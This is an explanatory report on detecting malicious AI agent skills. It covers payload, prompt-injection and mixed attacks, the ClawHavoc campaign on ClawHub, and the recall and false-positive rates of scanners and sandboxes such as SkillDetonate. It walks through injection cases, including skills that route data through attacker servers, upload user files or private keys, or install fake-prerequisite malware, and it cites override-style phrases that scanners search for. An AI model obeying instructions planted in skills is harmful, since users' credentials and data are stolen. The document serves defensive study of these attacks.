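# Specialised detectors for malicious AI agent skills: what each one catches, how to route findings, and what a verdict shows

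## Agent skills and the three ways they can be malicious

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, read files and call online services on a user's behalf. Skills are add-ons that give an agent further abilities, such as filling in PDF forms or tracking share prices. Each skill is a folder of plain-language instructions for the agent, often with program code as well. Developers publish skills on registries, which are public sites from which users install them.

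A malicious skill can carry its attack in the instructions, in the code, or in the way the two work together. The tools that inspect skills for attacks, called detectors or scanners, rarely cover all three equally well. Antivirus engines and code scanners look for harmful programs, while filters for language models look for harmful text. How useful a scan result is therefore depends on where an attacker would have put the attack, which depends on how agents use skills.

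### What a skill contains and how an agent uses it

Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. Coding agents from other companies, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, also support it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains the design.

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in a skill, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header that names the skill and describes, in at most 1,024 characters, what it does and when to use it. The instructions follow, in any format. The skill's folder may also contain scripts (programs the agent can run), reference documents, and assets such as templates.

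The agent reads this material in stages. At startup it reads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens apiece (a token is a word or part of one). When a user's request matches a description, the agent reads all of SKILL.md. It opens the other files or runs the scripts only when the task calls for them. In Anthropic's worked example, a skill for PDF documents keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, which the agent opens only when it has a form to fill. This saves space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can attend to at once. To save more space, the agent can also run a script without first reading its code, such as the one in the PDF skill that lists a form's fields.

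Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that installing a skill typically gives it the user's full privileges on the machine, with minimal scrutiny and few requests for confirmation.

MCP servers are a second kind of add-on whose text can influence what an agent does. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and outside services, and describes those tools in plain language. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that agents may treat these descriptions as instructions, so a false or altered description can misdirect an agent even if all its skills are harmless. MCP servers differ from skills mainly in where their code runs. Liu and colleagues describe MCP code as running on separately administered servers, whereas a skill's scripts run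 on the user's own computer. However, some MCP servers also run locally, and audits cited by Koc and colleagues found that these can enable serious attacks too.

### Payload, language-based and mixed attacks

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, a benchmark of malicious skills, define a skill as a pair:

S = (M, C)

Here M is the instruction document, SKILL.md, which the agent reads, and C = {c₁, …, cₙ} is the set of scripts, which the computer executes. C is often empty. Koc and colleagues took a snapshot of ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, on 31 May 2026. It contained 67,453 public skills, and only about 10% included code files in the released data.

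In a payload attack, which Guo and colleagues call code injection, the harm comes from code that a computer executes. The code is usually in C, but it can also be in M, as a block of commands inside the instruction file. For example, a real skill named math-calculator offers arithmetic in its description, but its script connects to an attacker's computer and gives the attacker a command line on the user's machine. Guo and colleagues matched the script to a malicious package from PyPI, the public library of Python software, which had the same code with a different address. Attackers have in effect reused old package malware in skills, and a scanner designed for packages can look for it there.

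A language-based attack uses text that causes harm when the agent reads and obeys it. The wider literature calls this prompt injection. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) documents a skill that presents itself as a stock-analysis tool but tells the agent to send every request for market data through a server the attacker controls. The attacker can then see which shares a user looks up, the user's portfolio identifiers, and any session tokens (temporary keys that keep a user logged in). Other attacks of this type never touch the user's files. The taxonomy in Guo and colleagues' benchmark includes instructions that insert biased or false content into the agent's answers and instructions that secretly change its task.

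A mixed attack splits the harmful chain between M and C. The instructions have the agent prepare an intermediate item, which a script then uses to complete the attack. For example, the instructions in a hypothetical report-formatting skill have the agent save a settings file during setup, and the skill's script later loads the file and acts on it. Together, these steps send the user's documents to an outsider. But saving and loading settings are each normal, so a reviewer who checks only the instructions or only the script may find nothing worth reporting.

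Real skills do not always fit one label. The most common trick among known malicious skills on ClawHub is to list a helper program as a prerequisite in the instruction file, when the helper is actually malware. The skill itself may contain no harmful program. Guo and colleagues use one such skill, google-workspace, to illustrate prompt injection. But they also report that 86.3% of the 703 malicious skills they collected from the wild rely on a fake prerequisite, and that prompt injection is nearly absent from the same collection. They therefore appear to have labelled most of these skills as code injection. Either label is defensible, because the attack uses persuasive text to deliver a harmful program. But if these skills are labelled as code injection, a detector's result on "code injection" in the wild covers many skills whose only suspicious content is a paragraph of English.

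### What counts as malicious

Liu and colleagues call a skill malicious when it meets two conditions. It must show at least one harmful behaviour from a list of six:

- theft of credentials
- transmission of sensitive data to outside parties
- download and execution of outside code
- use of permissions beyond the stated function
- manipulation of the agent
- hidden functions that a reader could not infer from the description.

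And the implementation must indicate intentional abuse rather than an accidental bug.

Intent is the harder condition to check. A script that reads environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys, may be loading its configuration or stealing secrets. Liu and colleagues started with 98,380 skills and selected 4,287 that matched suspicious patterns. They ran these in isolated containers with decoy credentials. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 762 skills that had triggered at least one warning sign, which left 157 confirmed as malicious.

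A vulnerable skill can be dangerous without meeting the second condition. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) separates clearly and intentionally malicious skills from a large group with poor security practices: passwords written into the code, unsafe execution of commands, and excessive permissions. An attacker may exploit such a skill, but its author did not intend harm. Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of the skills in their collection as malicious, while an earlier study they cite flagged 26.1% as potentially risky. The studies used different methods, so the ratio between these figures means little, but reading the 26.1% as a rate of malice would probably overstate the threat many times over.

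Some skills are honest but have risky powers. Koc and colleagues describe two examples: granola, which copies a user's meeting notes to local files through a desktop application's login session, and whoop-central, which handles biometric health data and access tokens. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, gave both a risk score of 100, but the registry rated them clean because they work as described. Such a finding is an advisory, meaning a warning about a skill's risky powers rather than a judgment that it is malicious. The registry's rating depends largely on disclosure. A third skill, roku, comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer and controls a media player as advertised, but it also accepts commands through channels that its documentation does not adequately disclose. The registry rated it suspicious, which Koc and colleagues attribute to poor disclosure rather than malice.

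Registries also ban skills that help their users abuse other people. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* prohibits tools for purposes including ban evasion, fraud, covert surveillance and non-consensual impersonation. The person who installs such a skill is usually the abuser rather than the victim. A skill named browse, which openly promotes ways around websites' bot defences, received a malicious verdict on ClawHub even though it need not harm its user. A verdict, the final decision on a skill, can therefore rest on policy as well as on signs of an attack. "Malicious" has a broader meaning in a registry's data than in Liu and colleagues' definition, so counts under the two meanings are not interchangeable.

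### The ClawHavoc campaign and the decision to scan every skill

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. It became very popular in early 2026, and ClawHub grew with it. To publish a skill there, a user needed only a GitHub account at least a week old, according to *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy. Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. Four days later, seven accounts released 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu.

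The security company Koi made the attack public on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub found 341 malicious ones, about 12%, and traced 335 of them to what appeared to be one campaign. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video tools, automatic updaters and office integrations. Their professional-looking documentation directed users to install the fake prerequisite described above. On Apple computers, this delivered Atomic Stealer, commercial malware that collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February, Koi had raised its count to 824, and the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

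Antiy's earlier count was higher, at 1,184 malicious packages from 12 author accounts as of 5 February. The gap probably exists because Antiy searched ClawHub's historical repository, including packages the registry had already removed, while Koi audited the skills on offer. Registry growth cannot explain it, since Antiy's count is older. Figures for a single account also show how quickly the totals changed and how much they depend on the method. On 2 February VirusTotal had analysed 314 malicious skills from hightower6eu, and three days later Antiy attributed 677 packages to it. Two accounts produced about 90% of Antiy's total, so the high count reflects mass uploading more than a large number of attackers.

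Other audits came out far lower. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills on ClawHub. That count includes only skills confirmed by hand, omits flagged skills the researchers had no time to review, and counts each skill once regardless of how many versions it had. *ClawdPwned*, which audited 2,556 ClawHub skills against a standard list of risks for language-model applications, found 49 that were likely malicious. By contrast, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, cites an estimate by the security firm Bitdefender that roughly 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed carried malicious payloads. None of these numbers is a settled rate of malice on ClawHub, but they all indicate that the attack was real and large for such a young registry.

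The campaign also exposed a weakness in ordinary malware scanning. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files against dozens of antivirus engines, examined one of the fake skills, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool. No engine flagged the package, which contained almost no code. The harm lay in the steps its instructions set out. VirusTotal's Code Insight tool did identify the problem. It uses a language model to read the whole skill, starting from SKILL.md, and summarise what the skill would do.

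In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub, as The Hacker News reported in *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). According to the announcement, ClawHub packs each skill into a single file, computes a digital fingerprint of it and looks for that fingerprint in VirusTotal's database. If the database has no earlier analysis by Code Insight, ClawHub uploads the package for a new one. ClawHub automatically approves skills rated benign, adds a warning label to suspicious ones and immediately blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day in case a clean skill becomes malicious. "VirusTotal" can therefore refer to two different detectors, a collection of antivirus engines or Code Insight, a language model that reads instructions. A statement that VirusTotal found nothing doesn't show which one analysed the skill.

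OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, signed the announcement with Jamieson O'Reilly, OpenClaw's lead security advisor, and Bernardo Quintero of VirusTotal. They described the scan as "one layer" and warned users that a clean result does not make a skill safe. OpenClaw acknowledged that harmful instructions in natural language would not trigger a virus signature. ClawHub added another automated review, but between February and May 2026 Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that nothing had blocked. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

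### Recall, precision and false-positive rate

A positive is a detector's report that a skill is suspicious or malicious. It is evidence, but it may be wrong. Three measures describe how often a detector is right, and all three are calculated from the same four counts. The table below uses invented figures for a detector that has scanned 1,000 skills, 50 of them malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
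|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious skills | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Benign skills | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious skills that the detector flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of benign skills that it flags (95 of 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious (40 of 135, or about 30%). A detector can therefore catch most malicious skills and flag few benign ones, yet still be wrong about most of the skills it flags, because benign skills are so much more numerous.

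Precision is the easiest of the three to estimate on a live registry, since someone only has to check the flagged skills. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a test on about 150,000 skills from seven registries, in which its detector flagged 620. Two of the researchers examined each flagged skill and confirmed 400 as malicious, a precision of about 65%. The detector's recall is unknown because nobody reviewed the skills it didn't flag to see how many were malicious.

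Measuring recall requires a test set in which the malicious skills are already known. Guo and colleagues' benchmark contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 that its makers treat as benign because they had passed ClawHub's screening and were among its most downloaded. This near-even split makes precision look better than it would be on a registry. If the invented detector above scanned 500 malicious and 500 benign skills, it would flag 400 of the malicious skills and 50 of the benign ones, so the same detector's precision would rise from 30% to 89%.

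Recall also depends on the test set, because it averages over the attacks in the set. Suppose a detector catches every payload attack and no language-based ones. Its recall is 90% on a set with nine payload attacks for each language-based one, but 50% on an even mix.

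## Detectors for executable payloads

Defenders can look for payload attacks with methods developed for ordinary malware. The simplest method checks files against a list of known malicious ones. More demanding methods apply rules for suspicious code, model how data moves through a program, or log what the program does when it runs.

A hypothetical skill named cloud-costs shows what each method can find. Its stated purpose is to summarise a user's spending on cloud services, but its script reads the file on the user's computer that stores cloud access keys and sends the contents to an attacker-controlled server.

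An honest skill can behave in much the same way. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes research-lookup, a skill whose script reads a user's OpenRouter key and sends it to OpenRouter, a service that provides access to language models, to authorise a request. Both scripts read a secret and send it over the network. They differ in where the secret goes and why, so a detector needs information about the destination or the purpose to tell them apart.

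### Known files and known publishers

A hash is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. A scanner can compute the hash of every file in a skill and look each one up in a database of known malware. The check is fast and a match is rarely wrong, but it only catches exact copies of files already identified as malicious. Changing a single character gives a file a different hash. The script in math-calculator copies PyPI malware and changes only the attacker's address, so a hash of the original would not match it. If cloud-costs is new, its hash won't be in the database either.

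Reputation checks can flag a new file based on the history of things connected to it, such as the account that published it, the addresses it contacts and the packages it installs. If hightower6eu had published cloud-costs, or if the script contacted a server already linked to malware, a scanner could report the skill without examining its code. But a new account or server has no history for these checks to use.

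*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied a more basic check to 6,309 skills from two registries, testing whether the packages, source repositories and publisher accounts they refer to exist. A lookalike package registered by an attacker passes this test because it exists. The study also found that 2,830 of the 2,871 skills with declared dependencies had at least one dependency with no fixed version. Installing such a skill later may bring in code that no scanner has examined.

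Antivirus engines look for signatures, which are features shared by a family of malicious programs, so they can recognise variants with different hashes. VirusTotal's success depends heavily on whether a skill contains or downloads something its engines already recognise. Guo and colleagues found that, among the skills they collected in the wild, VirusTotal flagged 99.3% of those that deliver malware but only 3 of the 33 that steal credentials. The script in cloud-costs uses standard functions to open a file and send a request, as much legitimate software does, so it would probably pass.

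Timing also affects antivirus results. The engines missed the fake Yahoo Finance skill during the ClawHavoc campaign, but antivirus companies had probably added signatures for the campaign by the time Guo and colleagues ran their test. A clean antivirus result is therefore least reliable in the first days of a new attack. Besides any new signatures, Code Insight may have contributed to the 99.3%.

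### Rules for suspicious text

Pattern rules can flag a file that nobody has seen before. A regular expression, or regex, describes a text pattern, such as any web address or any variable name that contains "password". YARA is a tool for writing more elaborate rules, which can combine regexes, exact phrases and byte sequences with logical conditions. For example, a rule can match any file that contains one phrase and either of two others.

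Liu and colleagues used 14 patterns to select the candidates for their sandbox, and two of them would match cloud-costs. One matches code that opens files in the folders that usually hold SSH and Amazon cloud keys. The other matches web requests to any address except the user's own computer. But research-lookup would also match two patterns, the same one for web requests and another for code that reads environment variables with names containing words such as "key" or "token".

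A scanner that raised an alarm only when a skill both harvested credentials from environment variables and sent data to outside addresses would have missed 99 of Liu and colleagues' 157 confirmed malicious skills, and it would still flag research-lookup. Of the 157, 58 did both, 43 only harvested credentials, 21 only sent data, and 35 did neither. The two behaviours occurred together more often than chance would predict.

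Pattern rules also raise many alarms about harmless text. Liu and colleagues examined the false positives of Skill Scanner, an open-source tool from the networking company Cisco, and traced them to three weaknesses:

- The rules could not tell similar functions apart. Python's `re.compile()` only prepares a text search, but it triggered a warning about code injection because a rule matched any use of `compile()`.
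- The rules treated documentation and test files like working code, so a fake key named "test-key-123" looked like a leaked credential.
- The rules mistook routine maintenance for an attack. A command that clears temporary files while building a container triggered a warning about destructive operations.

Liu and colleagues put the scanner's precision at 1.1% or less. How often it misses malicious code is harder to measure. A program can carry out the same action in many ways, and a rule catches only those its author anticipated.

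### Syntax trees and taint tracking

A syntax tree represents the structure of a program. It separates function calls from comments and quoted text, and shows which function a call refers to. A scanner that builds one can tell `re.compile()` from the built-in `compile()`, which turns text into runnable code. The scanner needs source code in a programming language it can parse, so it finds little in a compiled program and nothing in an English instruction in SKILL.md that tells the agent to run a command.

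For cloud-costs, a syntax tree would show that the script opens a file and makes a web request. Neither call is dangerous by itself, so a scanner needs something to compare them with. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, Qualixar, that infers a skill's capabilities from its syntax tree and flags any that exceed the skill's declared permissions.

Such a comparison is only as reliable as the declaration. A skill's header can list tools that the agent may use without asking the user, but it does not restrict the skill to them. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers Pandey and colleagues could read, only 770 listed any tools, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do. The format also has no specific way to declare access to credentials, the capability that matters most in cloud-costs.

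Taint tracking checks whether data flows between the two calls. It marks data from a sensitive source, follows it through the program, and raises an alert if the data reaches a sink, such as a network request. Suppose the script in cloud-costs stores the contents of the key file in a variable *a*, builds a message *b* from *a*, and sends *b*. The tracker marks *a* because it came from the key file, marks *b* because it was built from *a*, and raises an alert when *b* enters the web request. If the script opened the key file but sent only an unrelated usage report, the tracker would raise no alert.

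Taint tracking does not clear research-lookup, because the OpenRouter key does travel from a sensitive source to the network. The scanner would also need to recognise OpenRouter as a proper destination for an OpenRouter key. A tracker that follows only program code cannot follow data that a script passes to the agent and the agent then passes on.

Chen and Ji (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, tested a static scanner on 2,266 skills covering 16 types of attack. The scanner combines taint tracking with four other kinds of check, including pattern rules and a comparison of capabilities. It detected 93% of data theft but only 42% of prompt injection, and it missed every attack that used common shell commands to destroy data on the computer. Taint tracking follows secret data as it moves, and these attacks don't need to move any. Flagging every deletion would also catch harmless ones, as Cisco's false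 alarm about temporary files shows.

It is less clear how many more attacks taint tracking catches once a scanner has good pattern rules. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that a scanner named SkillFortify found 250 of 270 malicious skills by pattern matching alone, and that its information-flow analysis found none of the remaining 20. SkillFortify also raised no false alarms on 270 benign skills, but these were artificial skills generated to contain no malicious behaviour. The paper acknowledges that real skills, which often run other programs and use the network, would be a harder test. The benign skills were therefore too easy to show whether information-flow analysis reduces false alarms.

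### Why counting alerts fails

Truong-Le and colleagues tested three static scanners on harder material. They collected 700 skills, used 560 to choose the scanners' settings, and kept the other 140 (80 malicious and 60 benign) for the final test.

The first scanner was a large set of general-purpose YARA rules. The second was OSS-Detect-Backdoor, a Microsoft tool that uses regexes to find backdoors in open-source packages. The third was Cisco's Skill Scanner in its default configuration, which combines YARA rules with inspection of code and data flows. For each scanner, the researchers chose a minimum number of alerts for calling a skill malicious: 11 for YARA, 6 for OSS-Detect-Backdoor and 1 for Cisco.

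| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Mean alerts, malicious skills | Mean alerts, benign skills | Median alerts, malicious skills | Median alerts, benign skills |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YARA | 0.91 | 0.82 | 60.05 | 105.78 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 0.33 | 0.28 | 6.34 | 11.70 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 0.91 | 0.55 | 2.10 | 1.83 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

YARA and Cisco's scanner each caught 73 of the 80 malicious skills, but YARA also flagged 49 of the 60 benign ones and Cisco's scanner flagged 33. YARA's precision was 60%. Flagging every skill would have given a precision of 57%, because 80 of the 140 were malicious.

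If 1% of the skills in a registry were malicious, a scanner with the same recall and false-positive rate as Cisco's would be right about fewer than 2 in every 100 skills it flagged.

Both YARA and OSS-Detect-Backdoor raised more alerts on average for benign skills than for malicious ones. This doesn't make a low count a sign of malice, because the medians are close and a few benign skills with very high counts probably account for much of the difference. YARA raised 814 alerts for one benign skill, while its highest count for a malicious skill was 304.

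The AUC is a better test of the counts. It measures how often a randomly chosen malicious skill has more alerts than a randomly chosen benign one, so a useless count would score 0.5. On the 560 skills used to choose the settings, YARA scored 0.47 and OSS-Detect-Backdoor scored 0.49. Cisco's scanner, which was designed for skills, scored 0.72.

Counting alerts fails because each alert marks an operation that could be part of an attack, and legitimate software performs many such operations. A skill that manages a company's servers may read keys, start programs and contact other computers in dozens of places, while the theft in cloud-costs takes a few lines. The number of alerts therefore tends to rise with the size of a skill and the variety of its work, and a small attack may add only one or two.

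Changing the threshold does not solve the problem. Three-quarters of the benign skills in the test had 22 or more YARA alerts, twice the number needed to count as malicious, while about a quarter of the malicious skills had 22 or fewer. A threshold just above 22 would clear only about a quarter of the benign skills and miss about a quarter of the malicious ones.

The exact rates are uncertain because the test was small. Two-thirds of the benign skills in the full collection came from a curated public list, and Truong-Le and colleagues did not check them independently. Some apparent false positives could therefore be real attacks, although mislabelled skills are unlikely to explain 49 alarms out of 60. To reduce false alarms, the researchers built a framework that combines static results with sandbox evidence and language-model judgments.

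### What a sandbox run records

In a sandbox run, a detector executes the skill in an isolated environment and records what the skill does. A program can open a file, start another program or connect to a server only through requests to the operating system, called system calls. A monitor can log these calls however the code is written or disguised.

Liu and colleagues logged system calls, file changes and network traffic in their containers, where they used fake API and SSH keys as decoy credentials. They ran each skill several times with different inputs, some written by a language model to suit the skill's description. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers reviewed a skill by hand if it sent out a fake key, contacted an undocumented address, decoded hidden code or unexpectedly sought administrator privileges.

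If cloud-costs ran in such a sandbox, the system-call log would record its script opening the key file and connecting to a server, and the outgoing message would contain the fake key. Someone would still have to judge whether the server was a legitimate destination.

Skills complicate sandboxing because an agent normally decides which scripts to run and when. Guo and colleagues therefore had a coding agent, OpenCode, use each skill they had generated for their benchmark. They gave the agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose and monitored every program that started as a result. Each malicious skill came with a list of expected signs of the attack, such as a server address, a file path or a command. They kept a skill in the benchmark if at least one of these signs appeared.

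The median payload attack in the benchmark produced seven of the expected signs, and the median mixed attack produced six, so one successful run can provide several independent clues. But Guo and colleagues knew which signs to look for in each skill. A registry that runs an unfamiliar skill has no such list and must decide which of many recorded events are suspicious.

The agent also produces events of its own. For some skills, Pandey and colleagues ran a control in which the agent worked without the skill. In every control run, the agent ran shell commands and accessed environment variables, so neither event could be attributed to the skill. Most of the 6,309 skills had no control run, so their logs record what happened while the skill was in use but do not always show that the skill caused it.

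### SkillDetonate and the movement of marked data

Ji and colleagues designed a sandbox detector, SkillDetonate, to follow sensitive data even when it passes through the agent. An ordinary agent uses the skill inside a container. In the reported tests, this was OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. SkillDetonate controls the file system and responds to each attempt to open a file in one of three ways:

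- If the file belongs to the skill, SkillDetonate provides the real contents.
- If the file is outside the skill and on a list of sensitive files, such as SSH keys, SkillDetonate provides a unique marker, such as "#data1", in place of the contents.
- If the file is anything else, SkillDetonate reports that it does not exist.

The detector then follows the marker in three places. The first is between files and programs. If a program reads a marked file, SkillDetonate treats every file that the program later writes as marked too. It does not need to find the marker's text in the new file, so it can still follow data that has been compressed or encrypted. The second is inside a single program, such as one that encodes the data and sends it without writing a file.

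The third is the agent's context. Outside software cannot easily trace how a language model uses a piece of information, but the agent has received only the marker, never the real secret. If "#data1" later appears in a command or message the agent writes, that text must have come from the sensitive file.

SkillDetonate reports an attack when a skill violates either of two policies. Under the confidentiality policy, marked data must not reach a network address outside a list of trusted destinations. Under the integrity policy, once the agent has read the skill, the skill may cause changes only in approved folders and may not install or run programs from untrusted sources. The integrity policy lets the detector catch some attacks that steal nothing, such as overwriting the user's files.

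For cloud-costs, the script would open the key file, receive a marker and send it to the attacker's server, which would break the confidentiality policy. The policy would also be broken if the instructions told the agent to read the file and pass the contents to the script, because the marker would appear in the agent's command. The destination list can also clear legitimate skills that send a key to the service that issued it, if the operator has listed that service.

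SkillDetonate also tests instructions that a skill creates while it runs, which a scanner that reads only the original package would miss. It treats any file that a skill creates in its own folder as part of the skill. If the file type suggests instructions, as with a .md file, SkillDetonate passes the text to the agent in the same session, and the agent acts on it as though it had come with the original package. When Ji and colleagues switched this step off, detection fell from 95.3% to 30% on skills whose real instructions appeared only during a run.

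According to the abstract, SkillDetonate detects 97% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2%, and 87% of real-world attacks. The detailed results support these numbers, but the 97% comes from 150 synthetic malicious skills, each tested in its original form and two disguised forms. SkillDetonate caught 98.0%, 96.7% and 95.3% of the three forms, an average of 96.7%. It caught 89.3% of a fourth set, disguised with a method from another study. Including that set lowers the average to 94.8%.

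The 87% is an average over the same three forms of real malicious skills from Guo and colleagues' collection. On the unmodified skills, SkillDetonate caught 87.6%, while Cisco's static scanner caught 98.6%. After the researchers disguised the skills, Cisco's scanner caught only about 10%, while SkillDetonate still caught above 83%. Watching behaviour is therefore more resistant to disguise, though a static scanner can still do better on undisguised attacks.

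The real-world test also left out 81 of the collection's 703 skills, because their attacks did not work in a single Linux sandbox. Ji and colleagues argue that testing only the other 622 makes their recall figure a lower bound. For a registry that used SkillDetonate as tested, recall seems more likely to be lower than that figure, since the detector would usually miss attacks that do not work in the sandbox. If it missed all 81, its recall on the unmodified collection would be about 78%.

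The 2% false-positive rate has the least evidence behind it. It comes from 150 benign samples, which appear to be three versions each of 50 synthetic skills, so 2% means three false alarms. With so few errors, the true rate for skills of this kind could plausibly be below 1% or above 5%. Ji and colleagues tested no benign skills from a real registry, where many legitimate skills use credentials and contact outside services. The 2% cannot fairly be compared with the 55% that Truong-Le and colleagues measured for Cisco's scanner, because the benign skills were so different.

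An experiment in the same study gives better evidence that tracking data is useful. When the researchers removed the markers and judged skills only by suspicious end results, average detection fell only from 96.7% to 95.8%, but the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%. Together with SkillFortify's results, this suggests that tracking data mainly helps detectors avoid flagging harmless skills, rather than find more malicious ones.

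SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's static scanner. That is a long wait for a user installing a skill, but a registry could run the test once, when a developer publishes the skill. One machine running one test at a time would need about four months to test the 67,453 skills in the ClawHub snapshot of May 2026.

### What a sandbox run misses

A sandbox can record only what happens during the run. Ji and colleagues classified every real malicious skill that SkillDetonate missed, and in most cases the agent had read the malicious instruction but not carried it out. Other skills needed a working server, a key or an account that the sandbox did not provide, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit.

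The detector can miss a malicious instruction if the agent in the sandbox ignores or refuses it, because there is then nothing to record. A user's agent might still obey the same instruction. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to follow every instruction and explore every branch inside the sandbox, but they have not built one.

Unused code is common in harmless skills too. Pandey and colleagues ran all but three of their 6,309 skills, without first selecting the suspicious ones. About half contained evidence that they could run shell commands, but the logs recorded shell use for only 518, roughly one in twelve of all the skills. The researchers also found a group of skills with a setup script that changes the agent's permanent configuration. The agent never ran the script because no other file in those skills mentions it, but a static scanner can still read it.

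The same study compared the threats found by its static and sandbox phases. In the static phase, a language model read every file, supported by a few fixed checks. In the sandbox phase, a second model judged the logs. Of the 336 skills flagged, the static phase alone flagged 292, the sandbox phase alone flagged 33, and both flagged only 11.

The lack of overlap shows that a sandbox run cannot simply replace a static scan, but these figures do not show which phase was more accurate. The researchers work on the scanner they tested, had no outside set of correct answers, and had not finished checking the flagged skills by hand. Two of the three threat types that the sandbox phase reported were already known to produce false alarms.

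Some malicious code runs only under certain conditions, such as after a set date, on a company's live servers or in a later session with the same user. A 60-second run in an ordinary container will usually miss it. Liu and colleagues tried to estimate how often this happened by reading 413 of the 4,130 skills that had matched their static patterns but they had not confirmed as malicious. They classified 93.2% of the sample as dormant malware.

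That figure should be treated with caution because the researchers based it on reading the code, without triggering the suspected attacks. If it held for all 4,130 skills, about 3,850 more would be malicious, nearly 25 times the number they confirmed. Their static patterns would also have been right about more than nine in ten candidates, yet they argue in the same paper that static analysis cannot reliably separate malicious code from ordinary code. The sample does show that many suspicious skills contain conditions the sandbox never met, but it is unknown how many would cause harm if those conditions were met.

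Longer runs and more realistic sandboxes would expose some of these attacks, but not a skill that changes only what the agent says. For example, a shopping skill might tell the agent to recommend one company's products whatever the user asks for. The agent would read the same files and contact the same websites as it would with a legitimate skill, so the biased answer would leave no distinctive trace in the system calls.

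Guo and colleagues faced this problem when they verified the language-based attacks in their benchmark. They searched the agent's answers for expected phrases, but relied mainly on an LLM judge to decide whether the skill had changed the agent's behaviour. The judge also counted an attack as verified if the agent recognised the malicious instruction and refused it. Of the generated language-based attacks, 75.8% passed verification, compared with 94.5% of the payload attacks.

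The judge's confidence was at least 70% for nearly all the language-based attacks that entered the benchmark, with a median of 97%. But the threshold for acceptance was also 70%, so these high scores are largely a result of selection. Stronger evidence for the labels comes from a manual check of 300 generated skills, 100 of each attack type, in which two researchers agreed with every label. For the language-based skills, the researchers had to rely on reading the instructions and the agent's answers, because the system-call logs contained no sign of the attack.

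## Detectors for language-based attacks

Legitimate skills are full of instructions. They tell the agent what to do ("always run the tests before saving"), assign it a role ("you are a careful tax assistant") and restrict its answers ("never quote a price without a source"). A detector that treated instructions as a sign of attack would flag every skill.

Most defences against prompt injection assume that the user's request is trusted and that the content the agent processes is only data. When an agent summarises a web page, for example, an order in the page is out of place. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* points out that a skill has no such boundary between instructions and data. The agent is supposed to follow the whole file, and an attacker only has to add a few commands to many legitimate ones. The detector therefore has to work out whether each instruction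 serves the task that the skill advertises.

### The purpose-mismatch test

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill whose stated purpose is to summarise CSV files. Its last step instructs the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. Summarising a file doesn't require sending it anywhere, so the instruction doesn't serve the stated purpose.

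Another skill might offer to check CSV files with an online validation service and contain an identical upload instruction. In that skill, the upload is part of the task. A detector that reads only the instruction can't distinguish the two skills, but one that also reads their descriptions can flag the summariser and clear the validator.

Yang and colleagues found that many false positives arise because detectors flag sensitive operations, such as access to credentials, without considering whether the skill needs them for its legitimate function.

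One weakness of the comparison is that the attacker also writes the description. The attention study found a skill that presents itself as a secure backup for credentials and uploads the user's private keys. Uploading fits that description, so a crude comparison would clear the skill. A more careful test would also check who receives the data and whether the skill takes more than the task needs. The package may not contain the answers, since an unfamiliar address could belong to an honest developer or an attacker.

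The same test works on MCP tool descriptions. A weather tool needs the name of a city, so a description that tells the agent to include the user's recent messages in each request fails the test.

### Rules for phrases and hidden characters

The pattern rules used on code can also search instructions. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* has rules that look for commands to ignore safety constraints, orders never to refuse a request, and instructions to send the conversation to an outside address. Its public code repository lists 68 patterns in all. Such rules are fast, give the same result every time, and point the reviewer to a particular line.

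As with code, though, they miss anything their authors did not anticipate. In the attention researchers' laboratory test, a strict set of regexes caught only 4 of 21 skills with injected instructions, although it raised no false alarms on 120 benign ones. Looser rules catch more wordings but wrongly flag ordinary text. Yang and colleagues describe a community scanner, skillscan-security, that scores combinations of words such as "ignore" and "instructions". Programmers often use "ignore" for files that a tool should skip, and they found that keyword rules can mistake such uses for prompt injection.

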